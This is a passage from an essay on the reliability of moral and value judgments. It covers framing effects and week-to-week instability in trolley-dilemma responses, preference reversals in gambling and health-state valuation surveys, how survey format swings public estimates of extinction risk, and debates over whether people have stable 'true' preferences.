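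Demaree-Cotton also doubts that the results extend to moral intuitions in general. Trolley problems are strange and difficult, and framing tends to have less influence on strongly held attitudes. The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau, for example, insists that no change of wording would alter his belief that deliberately torturing a child is wrong. Even among trolley problems, some judgments are steadier than others. In one of the studies she reviewed, the share of people who opposed diverting the trolley was 32% or 68% depending on the order of the cases, while the share who opposed pushing a man off a footbridge was 76% or 80%. Only 25 people saw each order, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman found a similar contrast in much larger groups. The philosophers in those groups were no less affected by order than other academics.

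### Changes in strength

Andow argues that even if framing rarely reverses a moral verdict, it would still cause trouble by changing how strongly people hold that verdict. Suppose John and Jane both think it is wrong to claim benefits without a legal entitlement, and both think the state should support people with certain disabilities. John holds the first view strongly and the second only weakly, while Jane does the opposite. They agree on both points but would probably design very different welfare systems.

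Even a brief influence can matter. In another of Andow's examples, students always have a class on climate change just after one on reproductive ethics, and the order temporarily weakens their sense of what we owe future generations. During the climate class, they may dismiss an argument they would otherwise have taken seriously, and this could shape what they write about for years.

The argument is sound, but Andow's evidence does not separate the strength of a verdict from its direction very well. In one of his examples, a trolley case involving a trapdoor, the average rating on a six-point scale was 3.24 in one order and 2.12 in the other. Both averages are below the midpoint of 3.5, which suggests that the same verdict became stronger. But according to Demaree-Cotton's figures for that case, 52% of people opposed opening the trapdoor in the first order and 80% in the second. Some of the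 change in the average must therefore have come from people who would have taken the opposite side in the other order.

Intuitionists could fall back on more basic judgments about which features of an act matter morally. Andow mentions a suggestion by the philosopher Philip Stratton-Lake that even people who would push the man off the footbridge agree that killing him counts against doing so. Andow (2019), in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, tested whether such judgments resist framing, and he considers the results fortunate for this kind of intuitionist. Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, also sees good news for intuitionism here. However, agreeing that both one death and five deaths matter doesn't tell people how to weigh them against each other, as a sacrificial dilemma requires.

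### Giving the same person both versions

To find out how many people change their judgments, researchers have to give each person both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of moral framing effect. They concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of *some* moral judgments. This is more cautious than a claim about moral intuitions in general, and it is compatible with Demaree-Cotton's point that many judgments may be steadier.

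*Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports how people respond when given a chance to correct themselves. In its main experiment, 1,313 people rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale and gave the two cases different ratings in 62% of the pairs. Even a one-point difference counted as inconsistent, and the average difference across all pairs was only about one point.

Everyone then rated the cases again. One group saw them one at a time, as before, and a second saw each pair together on one screen. A third group did the same as the second, after first reviewing their earlier ratings and judging whether they were consistent. People fully resolved 46% of their original inconsistencies, left 30% unchanged and made 7% worse.

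If people answered a little randomly each time, some inconsistencies would disappear by chance, but new ones would also appear. Total inconsistency across all pairs fell by an average of 23% among people who saw the cases separately and 38% among those who saw them together. Asking people to check their earlier ratings raised the reduction to 48%, but the further improvement was not statistically significant. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) found that people notice inconsistency more readily in others, so they may not be good at such checks.

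Showing cases together can make people more consistent, but it can also change which judgment they reach. *Moral preference reversals* describes experiments that compared directly killing one person to save many others with indirectly killing one person to save a few. People rated the direct killing as worse when they evaluated the acts separately but as better when they evaluated them together, perhaps because the number of people saved was easier to compare. This reversal violates procedure invariance.

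Inconsistent answers to different versions of a dilemma do not prove that a person's judgments are unstable over time. A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog points out that someone can hold contradictory intuitions that are each stable. To test stability, researchers have to ask exactly the same question again.

### The same dilemmas a week later

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, nearly all from the United Kingdom, to judge six sacrificial dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. Participants rated each act from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with 4 meaning "Neither". Everyone saw the dilemmas in the same order both times. Only the characters' names changed, so that people would be less likely to remember the texts.

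| Act that would cause one death | Correlation between weeks | Changed rating | Crossed the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making noise to draw a shark from five swimmers to one | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Diverting poisonous gas from five workers to one | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| Pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a railroad car | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| Killing a patient to give five others his organs | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
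| Killing a fellow hostage so the others can escape | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
| Smothering a crying baby to hide a group from soldiers | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |

The average correlation was 0.66. About half of all ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. About another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. The average reversal covered 3.6 points on a scale where the largest possible change is 6, so most reversals were not small shifts around the midpoint of 4.

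A correlation of 0.66 is consistent with this many reversals because it mainly measures whether people keep their positions relative to one another, not how often they stay on the same side of the midpoint. If the ratings in both weeks follow a normal distribution and the midpoint divides people evenly, the share of people who end up on opposite sides is arccos(r)/π, where r is the correlation. That share is 27% at 0.66, 25% at 0.70, which psychologists often accept as adequate for a test, and 14% at 0.90.

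The observed rate is lower than 27%, partly because opinion on some dilemmas was probably lopsided and partly because ratings of exactly 4 don't count as reversals. The organ dilemma had the fewest reversals but one of the lowest correlations. If nearly everyone rejects killing the patient, ratings vary little from person to person, so a few large reversals can lower the correlation substantially.

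In an earlier study, Helzer and colleagues (2017) also found a correlation of 0.66 and described people's judgments as highly consistent. But they had first averaged each person's yes-or-no answers across five dilemmas. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so a person could reverse two verdicts and keep the same score. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong calculated a correlation for each dilemma and then averaged the correlations, so the two figures do not measure quite the same thing.

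The instability was also widespread. While 46% of participants never crossed the midpoint, 33% crossed it on one dilemma, 16% on two and about 5% on three or more. If everyone had the same 14% chance of reversing each answer, we would expect about 40%, 40%, 16% and 4%. The observed figures are close to these, so a small group of careless or indecisive people can't account for most of the reversals.

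Sacrificial dilemmas are difficult, but judgments about them are not unusually unstable. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, expected these judgments to be less stable than answers to two questionnaires about general moral issues, but found similar stability on three measures. This result weakens Demaree-Cotton's suggestion that ordinary moral judgments are much more stable than judgments about trolley cases, although the study tested repetition rather than framing.

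### Did people have reasons for changing their minds?

A changed answer is not a concern if the person has thought of a better argument. To see how often this happened, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited their participants back after another week, and 241 of them gave usable answers. The researchers assumed that a change based on reasons would usually last, but people who had crossed the midpoint on a dilemma between the first and second weeks had about 4.9 times the odds of crossing it again between the second and third.

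Most people who had reversed their rating did not reverse it again, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong go somewhat too far in concluding that changes did not generally persist. In the last interval, 12% of all ratings crossed the midpoint. Given that rate, an odds ratio of 4.9 implies that roughly a third of the earlier reversals were followed by another, compared with about 9% of the other ratings.

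If each person had a fixed probability of answering "should" and answered independently each week, half of those who changed sides once would change back the next time, whatever that probability was. If all changes came from lasting reasons, almost none would change back. The estimate that a third did is between these, which suggests a mixture of random variation and more durable changes. But a change can last without being reasoned, for example because people remember their most recent answer.

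The participants' own reports give little support to the idea that reasons were the main cause of the reversals. Almost half said they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them with someone outside the study, but only 16% said they had changed their minds as a result. They made 19% of the reversals between the first two weeks, hardly more than their share of the sample. Open-mindedness had no clear relationship with reversals, and two measures of reflective thinking had only weak ones, in opposite directions. People can be wrong about why they changed an answer, so a better test would give some participants arguments against their judgments between sessions.

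Growing confidence does not explain the changes either. It could make ratings more extreme but would not move them across the midpoint. When people stayed on the same side, their new ratings were about as likely to be milder as more extreme. Other possible causes include mood, tiredness and inattention. If inattention is the main cause, people might be steadier about a real decision than about an online questionnaire.

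Even so, such changes matter to researchers who use a single dilemma to classify someone as a utilitarian, a person who judges acts by their overall consequences. About one participant in seven would be classified differently a week later. The changes also matter to the dispute over reliability, because two incompatible verdicts on the same act can't both be right, whether or not the wording changed, and comparisons between groups do not reveal these reversals. If 14% of people reversed their verdicts, with equal numbers switching in each direction, the percentages in the two groups would stay the same, and Demaree-Cotton's method would count no changes.

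## Surveys that put a value on lives and risks

Governments and health services use surveys to estimate how much the public values a life, a year of good health or a small reduction in risk. Respondents may choose between options, name a price, say how many years of life they would give up or compare numbers of patients. If people had settled values, these methods would give consistent answers, a property called procedure invariance. The answers often conflict, even when the outcomes are worded the same way. Psychologists first demonstrated the problem in the laboratory and later in a Las Vegas casino.

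### Choosing a bet and pricing it

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1, and the riskier bet offered a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2. The bets' average values were almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. The students chose one bet from each pair, and about an hour later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

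Students chose the safer bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they priced it higher in 94% of cases, so their choices did little to predict which bet they would price higher. Students whose prices contradicted their choice of the safer bet had rated their preference for it as strongly as consistent students did, so indifference does not explain the reversals.

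Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, whereas people choosing between two bets have no such starting point. Sellers priced the long shots $3.56 above their average value, but the safer bets 7 cents below it. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this account. The size of the prizes affected only prices, and the size of the losses affected only choices.

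In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, one student had chosen a safer bet over a long shot three times. He had always priced the safer bet at 400 points, but had priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550, and he said he was satisfied with all of these answers. If his last prices were what the bets were worth to him, his preference for the safer bet implied that he preferred 400 points to 550.

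In a third experiment, the researcher reminded 14 students of their earlier answers and let them revise those answers before they played the bets for money on a roulette wheel. When they chose the safer bet, they still priced the long shot higher 56% of the time.

### Three ways to value a health state

Health economists usually value a health state on a scale from 0 (dead) to 1 (full health). Multiplying this value by the number of years spent in that state gives quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which health services use to compare treatments. The table shows three ways to obtain the value. The first two examples come from *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years*.

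| Method | Question | Example of an answer | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | What chance of full health, with death as the alternative, would be as good as staying ill for certain? | 80% | 0.8 |
| Time trade-off | How many healthy years would be as good as 10 years with frequent headaches? | 7 | 0.7 |
| Person trade-off | How many people with the condition would we have to save to do as much good as saving 100 healthy people? | 125 | 100/125 = 0.8 |

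In *Trading people versus trading time*, Damschroder, Roberts and colleagues (2005) interviewed 64 members of the American public and asked them to think aloud. One group of 22 first compared 50 years with paraplegia to a shorter healthy life. The median answer gave paraplegia a value of about 0.77, which implies that saving 130 people with paraplegia is as good as saving 100 healthy people. The same group then said how many people with paraplegia they would have to cure of a life-threatening infection to match curing 100 healthy people of it. The median answer was 100, and 91% of the group valued the two sets of lives equally.

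The same respondents' answers about paraplegia can lead to opposite decisions, depending on the survey method. Suppose a hospital can save either 100 previously healthy people or 120 people with paraplegia. By the time trade-off, saving the 120 is worth 120 × 0.77, or about 92 healthy lives, so the hospital should save the 100 healthy people. By the person trade-off, it should save the 120 people with paraplegia.

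But they may not have been answering the same question both times. In the time trade-off, nearly half of the group imagined living with paraplegia themselves. In the person trade-off, hardly anyone did, and 68% mentioned considerations such as the equal worth of lives or the wish to avoid discrimination. One woman explained that she had first considered how the condition would affect her and then how she valued the two groups "as people". Someone can want to avoid paraplegia and, without contradiction, refuse to rank patients by it. On this view, the mistake is using answers from the time trade-off to decide whom to save.

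The person trade-off also gave inconsistent results. In another group of 22, the median respondent thought that preventing paraplegia in 135 people was as good as saving 100 healthy lives. Preventing one case was therefore worth about 0.74 of a life, which implies a value of only 0.26 for life with paraplegia. These figures are rough, since the same time trade-off question gave a median of 0.77 in the first group and about 0.43 in this one. Still, sampling error is very unlikely to explain the difference between 0.26 and the near-unanimous judgment that the lives were equal.

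*A New Preference Reversal in Health Utility Measurement* (Bleichrodt and Pinto Prades, 2007) reports a conflict that is harder to explain away, between how 300 Spanish adults ranked health outcomes and how they chose between treatments. Respondents ranked immediate death and several conditions that can follow a stroke. They then chose between two treatments, each with a 75% chance of full recovery. If the treatment failed, the patient died under the high dose or survived with one of the conditions under the low dose. Because the chance of recovery was the same, the choice should have depended only on whether the condition was worse than death.

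One condition left patients needing help with walking or with basic tasks such as washing. Of the 150 people who judged it, 49 ranked it above death but chose the treatment that could kill, while only one did the opposite. Careless mistakes would be more evenly split between the two directions. The reversal also appeared in a second experiment, which used neutral treatment names and derived the ranking from choices. A difference between choosing and giving a number therefore can't be the only cause here, though it may be for the bets.

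A person could defend both answers by rejecting cancellation, the principle that people should ignore a chance of recovery common to both options. Bleichrodt and Pinto Prades suggest that people anticipate disappointment, and a disability may seem worse to someone who had a good chance of avoiding it. That defense would justify the respondents' answers but not the standard gamble, which assumes that a condition has the same value whether it is certain or one possible outcome of a risk.

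People can also reverse their own ranking by using an arithmetic shortcut. In a 1997 experiment by Stalmeier and colleagues, which Bleichrodt and Pinto Prades describe, most people preferred living 10 years with migraine on five days a week to living 20 years with it. But when asked how many healthy years would be as good as each option, they usually gave a higher number for the 20 years. They seem to have applied a fixed proportion to both. Someone who counts each year with migraine as 0.4 of a healthy year will answer 4 for the 10 years and 8 for the 20, even if they would rather live the 10.

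### Paying to reduce a risk

Other surveys ask people how much they would pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. Economists convert the answers into a value per statistical life, which *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* describes as approximately the amount a person would pay divided by the size of the risk reduction. For example, if 10,000 people would each pay $600 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, we would expect one fewer death among them, and the value per statistical life would be $6 million.

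The calculation works only if people pay roughly in proportion to the risk. *Estimating a constant WTP for a QALY* distinguishes weak sensitivity to scale, which means paying more for a larger benefit, from strong sensitivity, which means paying about ten times as much for ten times the benefit, as long as the changes are small. If the same people would pay only $700 to remove a risk of 2 in 10,000, they show weak sensitivity but not strong sensitivity, and the calculated value of a life falls from $6 million to $3.5 million because the researcher asked about a different size of risk.

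The amount people say they would pay can change little with the size of the benefit. In *Willingness to pay for health gains*, a six-country survey about an early warning system for disease outbreaks, the average monthly payment was between €17 and €24 in every scenario. The highest average, €24.23, was for reducing the risk of immediate death from 60% to 20%, and was only about 39% more than in the basic scenario. It comes to about €290 a year. People who believed that the money would cut their own risk of death by 40 percentage points would surely pay far more. Respondents more likely named what seemed a reasonable contribution to a good cause. Limited incomes can explain why payments don't rise in proportion to such large benefits, but not why the average was so low.

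When people judge programs that would save others, they may respond more to the proportion saved than to the number. In a 1997 study, David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve funding. The median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. By these standards, an institute that saved 90,000 people from the second disease would not deserve funding, even though one that saved 9,000 from the first would.

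Prospect theory's value curve cannot explain this by itself, because with its exponent of 0.88, 100,000 lives would still be worth about eight times as much as 9,000. The proportions fit better, since 9,000 is 60% of the smaller total and 100,000 is 34% of the larger one. A high percentage probably suggests that a program works well, which is useful to know, but it does not make each life saved more valuable.

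### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec found in 2003 that people can compare things sensibly without a firm idea of what any of them is worth. They showed students goods such as wine and computer accessories. The students said whether they would buy each item at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay. Students with high digits offered much more than those with low digits. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the better of two wines and more for a cordless keyboard than for a trackball.

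Ariely and his colleagues called this pattern coherent arbitrariness because the first answer depends on an irrelevant number, but later answers are consistent with the first. In another experiment, students said how much they would have to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. Those given an initial figure of 50 cents asked for more than those given 10 cents, but both groups asked for more when the noise was longer. Replications found weaker effects, so the initial figure probably has less influence than these experiments suggested.

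If answers about risk follow the same pattern, asking one person to value several risk reductions is a poor test of the survey. Respondents can see that a larger reduction should be worth more and scale up their first answer, however arbitrary it was. Asking separate groups about reductions of different sizes is a harder test. *Population preferences for non-pharmaceutical interventions to control the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* did this with two versions of a survey on pandemic policy, in which the highest risk of infection was 25% in one and 35% in the other.

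### Estimates of human extinction

Surveys on catastrophic risk often ask how likely a disaster is, rather than how bad it would be or what people would pay to prevent it. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on such risks for experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions). According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

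The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates from the public, whose median answer was 5%. It then asked the same people again, but first showed them examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and had them answer by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by artificial intelligence, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

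The estimate of total extinction risk thus shrank by a factor of 750,000. Respondents can hardly have held both views, since a 5% risk would make extinction 15,000 times as likely as a particular person's death by lightning, while a risk of 1 in 15 million would make it 50 times less likely.

We can't attribute the fall to the "1 in X" format alone, because the examples changed at the same time. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said the examples clearly mattered. When the researchers removed the least likely ones, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to vary the format and the examples independently.

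The format in which people state a risk could still affect their answers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may think a 1 in 700 chance is higher than a 1 in 500 chance because 700 is the larger number. With percentages, anything below 1% requires decimals, and people who want to say "very unlikely" may settle for 1% or 2%. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes an earlier survey whose lowest option was 1%, labeled "No chance, almost no chance", so respondents could not report a risk of one in a million.

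Surveys that ask for percentages can also produce different results. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organization, describes its earlier survey of Americans on the chance that artificial intelligence would cause extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%, compared with 2% among the institute's college graduates. The different samples may explain some of this gap.

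When Karger gave the interview, the institute had not yet asked experts or superforecasters the "1 in X" question. Both groups have more practice with probabilities, and many experts had considered the subject before, so their answers might change less. But even a hundredfold change would affect how seriously a government should take their numbers.

These results concern beliefs about the world rather than preferences. The disease problem gives the probabilities, so people can switch programs without changing their minds about the chances. In the extinction survey, respondents could care just as much about humanity's survival after the second question as before it. The change in their estimates can still have a large effect on policy. With 8 billion people alive, a program that removed a tenth of the extinction risk would prevent 40 million expected deaths if the risk is 5%, but only about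 53 if it is 1 in 15 million.

Researchers can check probability estimates for accuracy when the true frequency is known, as with deaths from lightning or falling refrigerators. Karger says that early results from a few hundred people suggest that some ways of asking produce more accurate estimates of rare events than others. Researchers could then use the best format to ask about extinction, although a format that works for lightning might not work for an event that has never happened. Preferences can't be checked this way. If a survey finds that someone values paraplegia at 0.77 by one method and 1 by another, researchers have no outside data to show which value is correct.

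### The case for asking anyway

Researchers who value health states have tried to address these problems. A British study of a severe skin disease, *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers*, used trained interviewers, gave respondents practice tasks and monitored the data for quality. The interviewers offered a series of choices between 10 years with the disease and a shorter healthy life, rather than asking outright for a number of healthy years. They varied the length of the healthy life until the respondent found the two equally good.

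Some evidence supports this approach. Bleichrodt and Pinto Prades cite a 1990 experiment in which systematic preference reversals between bets disappeared when researchers worked out prices from a series of choices. But the reversal they found themselves persisted in a comparison between choices, so this technique does not solve the whole problem.

Interviewers can also check answers for contradictions. Yang, van Busschbach and colleagues (2017) examined interviews with 1,296 people in China, who each valued 10 health states, in *Logical inconsistencies in time trade-off valuation of EQ-5D-5L health states*. They counted an answer as inconsistent if the respondent gave a logically worse state a higher value, and looked for causes in the respondent, the interviewer and the interview itself. Such checks can identify people who misunderstood the task, but they can't detect disagreement between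 methods, because someone who ranks every state sensibly in a time trade-off may still give very different values in a person trade-off.

When Bleichrodt and Pinto Prades interviewed 50 of their respondents again after two to three weeks, all 50 ranked the stroke conditions exactly as before. These rankings were much steadier than the judgments in repeated sacrificial dilemmas, and they suggest that people can hold firm views about which disabilities are worse. But about half of those who had contradicted their ranking in the treatment choices did so again, so their conflict was not just a slip that a second interview would correct.

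If a method distorts answers in a predictable way, researchers can try to remove the distortion. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, valued three health states with both the standard gamble and the time trade-off. The values differed significantly at first, but not after corrections for loss aversion, the weighting of probabilities and the way the value of extra years changes as life gets longer. This is good evidence that the two methods can be reconciled, but making the corrections requires deciding what counts as a distortion. If a patient's strong aversion to losing years is part of what they care about, correcting for it removes some of the preference the survey was meant to measure.

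Values also depend on the length of life in the question. In *The time horizon matters*, Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015) found that British respondents tended to give three arthritis conditions lower values when they considered their own remaining life expectancy instead of 10 years. Living with pain for decades may really be worse per year than living with it for 10 years. If so, a single value per year is too simple, and better interviewing would not fix that problem.

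Economists can also compare survey answers with what people do. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* describes how the value of a statistical life can be estimated from surveys or from market behavior, such as the pay workers accept for dangerous jobs. Unlike survey respondents, workers bear the consequences of their choices, but they may misjudge the danger or have few other jobs to choose from. If both sources give similar values, we have more reason to trust the survey. But no labor market puts a price on preventing human extinction, and surveys may be the only evidence for many rare or unfamiliar risks.

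## Whether people have stable preferences to discover

When two survey methods give different values for the same disability, many economists hope that a better survey could show which value a person really holds. This assumes that such a value exists. The claim that framing effects are irrational depends on the same assumption, because changing an answer is a mistake only if one of the answers was right for that person.

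### From inconsistency to error

The usual argument that people make a mistake in the disease problem runs as follows:

1. The two versions describe the same two programs, and neither version gives the reader relevant information that the other lacks.
2. By the reader's own values, one program is better than the other.
3. Therefore, a reader who picks the sure option in one version and the risky option in the other picks the worse program at least once.

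One can make this argument without deciding how much risk is acceptable when lives are at stake. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) remark in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that it seems to prove that people choose badly even if no one knows which choices are good. They think both of its premises often do not hold.

The second premise depends on completeness, one of the assumptions of expected utility theory. A person's preferences are complete if, for any two options, they prefer one or are exactly indifferent. Indifference between the programs would also block the argument, but adding one more survivor under the sure option should make an exactly indifferent person prefer it in both frames. Exact ties should be rare among complicated options, so a person with complete preferences will nearly always prefer one option. McKenzie and colleagues allow an exception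 for problems like this one, where both options have the same average number of survivors, because a person who cares only about that average would be indifferent.

Tversky and Kahneman's pair of choices about money provides stronger evidence that shifting attitudes to risk can harm people. Most people chose the sure gain and the risky loss, a combination that leaves a person $10 worse off than the risky gain and the sure loss, whatever happens. Kahneman and Tversky found the same pattern with smaller stakes when students chose gambles they would actually play.

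McKenzie and colleagues accept that this example does not depend on completeness or on what the wording conveys. Anyone who wants more money should regret the popular pair. But the example does not show which attitude to risk is wrong, because a person can avoid that pair either by gambling on the gain or by accepting the sure loss. Tversky and Kahneman also had to set the amounts precisely, and McKenzie and colleagues doubt that such combinations often occur outside the laboratory. In the disease problem, by contrast, a government that faced the choice many times and switched programs with the wording would save as many people on average as one that never switched.

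### True preferences beneath the mistakes

Many behavioral economists accept that framing effects are mistakes and want to correct them. They work out what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning, and judge policies by how well they satisfy these "latent" preferences. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this approach preference purification. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularized it, attribute the errors to limited attention, information, cognitive ability and self-control.

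The approach works well when there is an independent standard. For example, some energy suppliers sell an identical product at different rates, and customers often fail to find the cheapest. Even Infante and colleagues, who criticize the approach, agree that we can reasonably call this a mistake, because we can assume customers want to pay less for the same energy. The double choice about money is similar, since nobody picks the worse pair once the options are combined.

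Such a standard is harder to find for the disease problem. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel suggest setting aside choices that people made when they could not pay attention or process information properly. If the remaining choices agree, researchers can use them to rank the options, and if they conflict, the options stay unranked. This cautious rule leaves the options in the disease problem unranked for people whose choice changes with the frame, unless one frame impairs their thinking. It is not obvious why reading about deaths should impair thinking more than reading about survivors, or the reverse.

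Bleichrodt, Pinto Prades and Wakker proposed a more ambitious method in 2001. They imagined a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's inconsistent survey answers. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers, then removes loss aversion and the distorted weighting of probabilities, which Bleichrodt and his colleagues regard as biases. The doctor can then use the resulting utilities in expected utility theory.

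Applying the same two corrections to the disease problem, with Tversky and Kahneman's estimates for money, shows a limit of this method. In the gain frame, the sure option scores 106 and the gamble 93. In the loss frame, the sure option scores −195 and the gamble −186. The preference still reverses because the value curve starts from a different reference point in each frame. Someone still has to decide whether to count from 600 deaths or from none, and removing the two biases does not settle that.

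Infante and colleagues make a more general objection with a thought experiment. Joe, an ordinary man, chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is an imaginary man with Joe's feelings, but with Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this knowledge may not determine how much enjoyment is worth how much health. If it doesn't, he can follow Joe's inclination to take the more prominent item without making an error in reasoning. Correcting Joe's errors would then leave his choice just as dependent on the display.

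If we insisted that a rational person must rank the cake and the fruit anyway, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking, and we would have no reason to think Joe had held it all along.

The statistician Leonard Savage, who developed his own version of expected utility theory, once changed one of his own preferences after redescribing the options. In one problem, he preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In another, he preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. These two preferences are inconsistent with the theory. Savage then redescribed all the options as draws from 100 numbered tickets. In each problem, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever option he chose, so he decided to ignore them and changed his second answer.

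Savage thought he had corrected an error, and a defender of purification could say that he had discovered his true preference. But Savage already accepted the theory that his original answers contradicted, and he resolved the conflict by adopting a new frame. Someone who gives special weight to certainty could study the same tickets and keep both answers.

Infante and colleagues also argue that purification assumes an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by basing it on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. This doesn't require a hidden reasoner who already has the right answer, so it avoids an implausible psychology. But a person who always takes the sure option and one who always gambles can both have coherent attitudes, so coherence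 alone doesn't determine which pattern someone who switches between them should follow.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman also defends purifying preferences when economists use them to measure well-being, but he denies that sound reasoning always produces a complete ranking. In *‘On the Econ within’*, a reply to Hausman, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticize.

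If careful thought revealed true preferences, we might expect it to weaken framing effects. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, asked half their participants to justify their choices and measured how much everyone enjoyed thinking. Neither justifying choices nor enjoying thinking reduced framing effects among people who each saw only one frame. When people saw both frames, those who enjoyed thinking were more consistent. Thinking evidently helps people be consistent once they can see that consistency is relevant, but it does not lead people who see different frames to the same answer, which a search for a hidden preference should do.

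### Preferences people build as they answer

In a 1991 article, "Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?", the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff contrasted two assumptions about people's values. One is that people have a ready answer to almost any well-phrased question about what they value. The other is that they have a few basic values and have to work out the rest when someone asks.

Slovic favors the second assumption and illustrates it with a joke about three baseball umpires, taken from Tversky and Thaler. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, and the second calls them as they are. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." On this view, people often form a preference while answering, so the way a researcher asks can influence what they prefer, not just how accurately they report it.

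In an experiment on highway safety, people's apparent preferences depended on how they were asked. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) described two programs, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose between them, 67% took the program that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same figures with one missing and filled in a value that made the programs equally good. If someone wrote a cost below the more effective program's actual $55 million, Tversky and his colleagues inferred that they would reject it at the actual price. By this method, only 4% favored the program that saved more lives.

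Slovic attributes the difference to the kind of thinking each task encourages. People who have to choose can look for a good reason, and saving more lives is easy to defend, while people who have to fill in a number must decide how much money a life is worth. Most people have probably never made a decision about that trade-off, so neither group was necessarily misreporting an earlier one.

The theory of constructed preference has also made successful predictions. Slovic and his colleagues expected people to give prizes more weight when both the prizes and the answers were in dollars. They therefore predicted that people would be less likely to choose one option but put a higher price on the other if the prizes were things like a week of free movies or a dinner for two. With such prizes, the rate of these reversals fell from 41% to 24%. In another experiment, they predicted that people would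 choose better air quality over a computer upgrade but put a higher price on the upgrade, and 41% of respondents did so.

But these experiments don't show that people construct all their preferences from nothing. The Spanish respondents who ranked stroke conditions gave the same ranking two to three weeks later, and nearly everyone prefers fewer deaths to more when nothing else differs. People also need values from which to construct an answer. A person could have firm views about death, disability and money and still have to work out how to trade them off.

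Some economists eventually eliminated the conflict between choosing and pricing bets by using markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. These results could mean that practice reveals people's real preferences. But the penalties also teach people that inconsistency loses them money, and they can learn to avoid it without discovering what a bet was already worth to them. We also can't use such markets to find out what people think about gambling with 600 lives.

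If preferences are constructed, researchers have to take some responsibility for them. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic wrote in 1993 that people who design surveys should work as architects of values instead of archaeologists. They recommended breaking a complicated question into parts and helping respondents combine their answers systematically. But two careful procedures could lead the same person to different values, and the theory gives no obvious reason to prefer either result. The philosopher Douglas MacLean raised a similar problem about informed consent. A doctor who explains a treatment helps form the patient's preference, and so has to avoid dominating the patient, but MacLean had no simple rule for doing this.

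### Preferences that leave some options unranked

McKenzie and colleagues question whether rational people need complete preferences. They give the example of someone who values a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20. This person would buy it for $5 and refuse to pay $25, but their values do not settle whether to pay $15. They are not indifferent at $15, because a one-cent discount would not settle the matter either. Rationality does not seem to require them to have an exact price.

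The same could be true of lives. Suppose a person's values imply only that saving 200 people has a utility between 0.3 and 0.4, on a scale where saving none of the 600 is 0 and saving all of them is 1. They should take the sure option if the gamble has a 1/4 chance of saving everyone, and gamble if the chance is 1/2. At 1/3, either option is consistent with their values. If they take the sure option in one frame and the gamble in the other, neither choice is worse by their own values, so the argument that they made a mistake fails.

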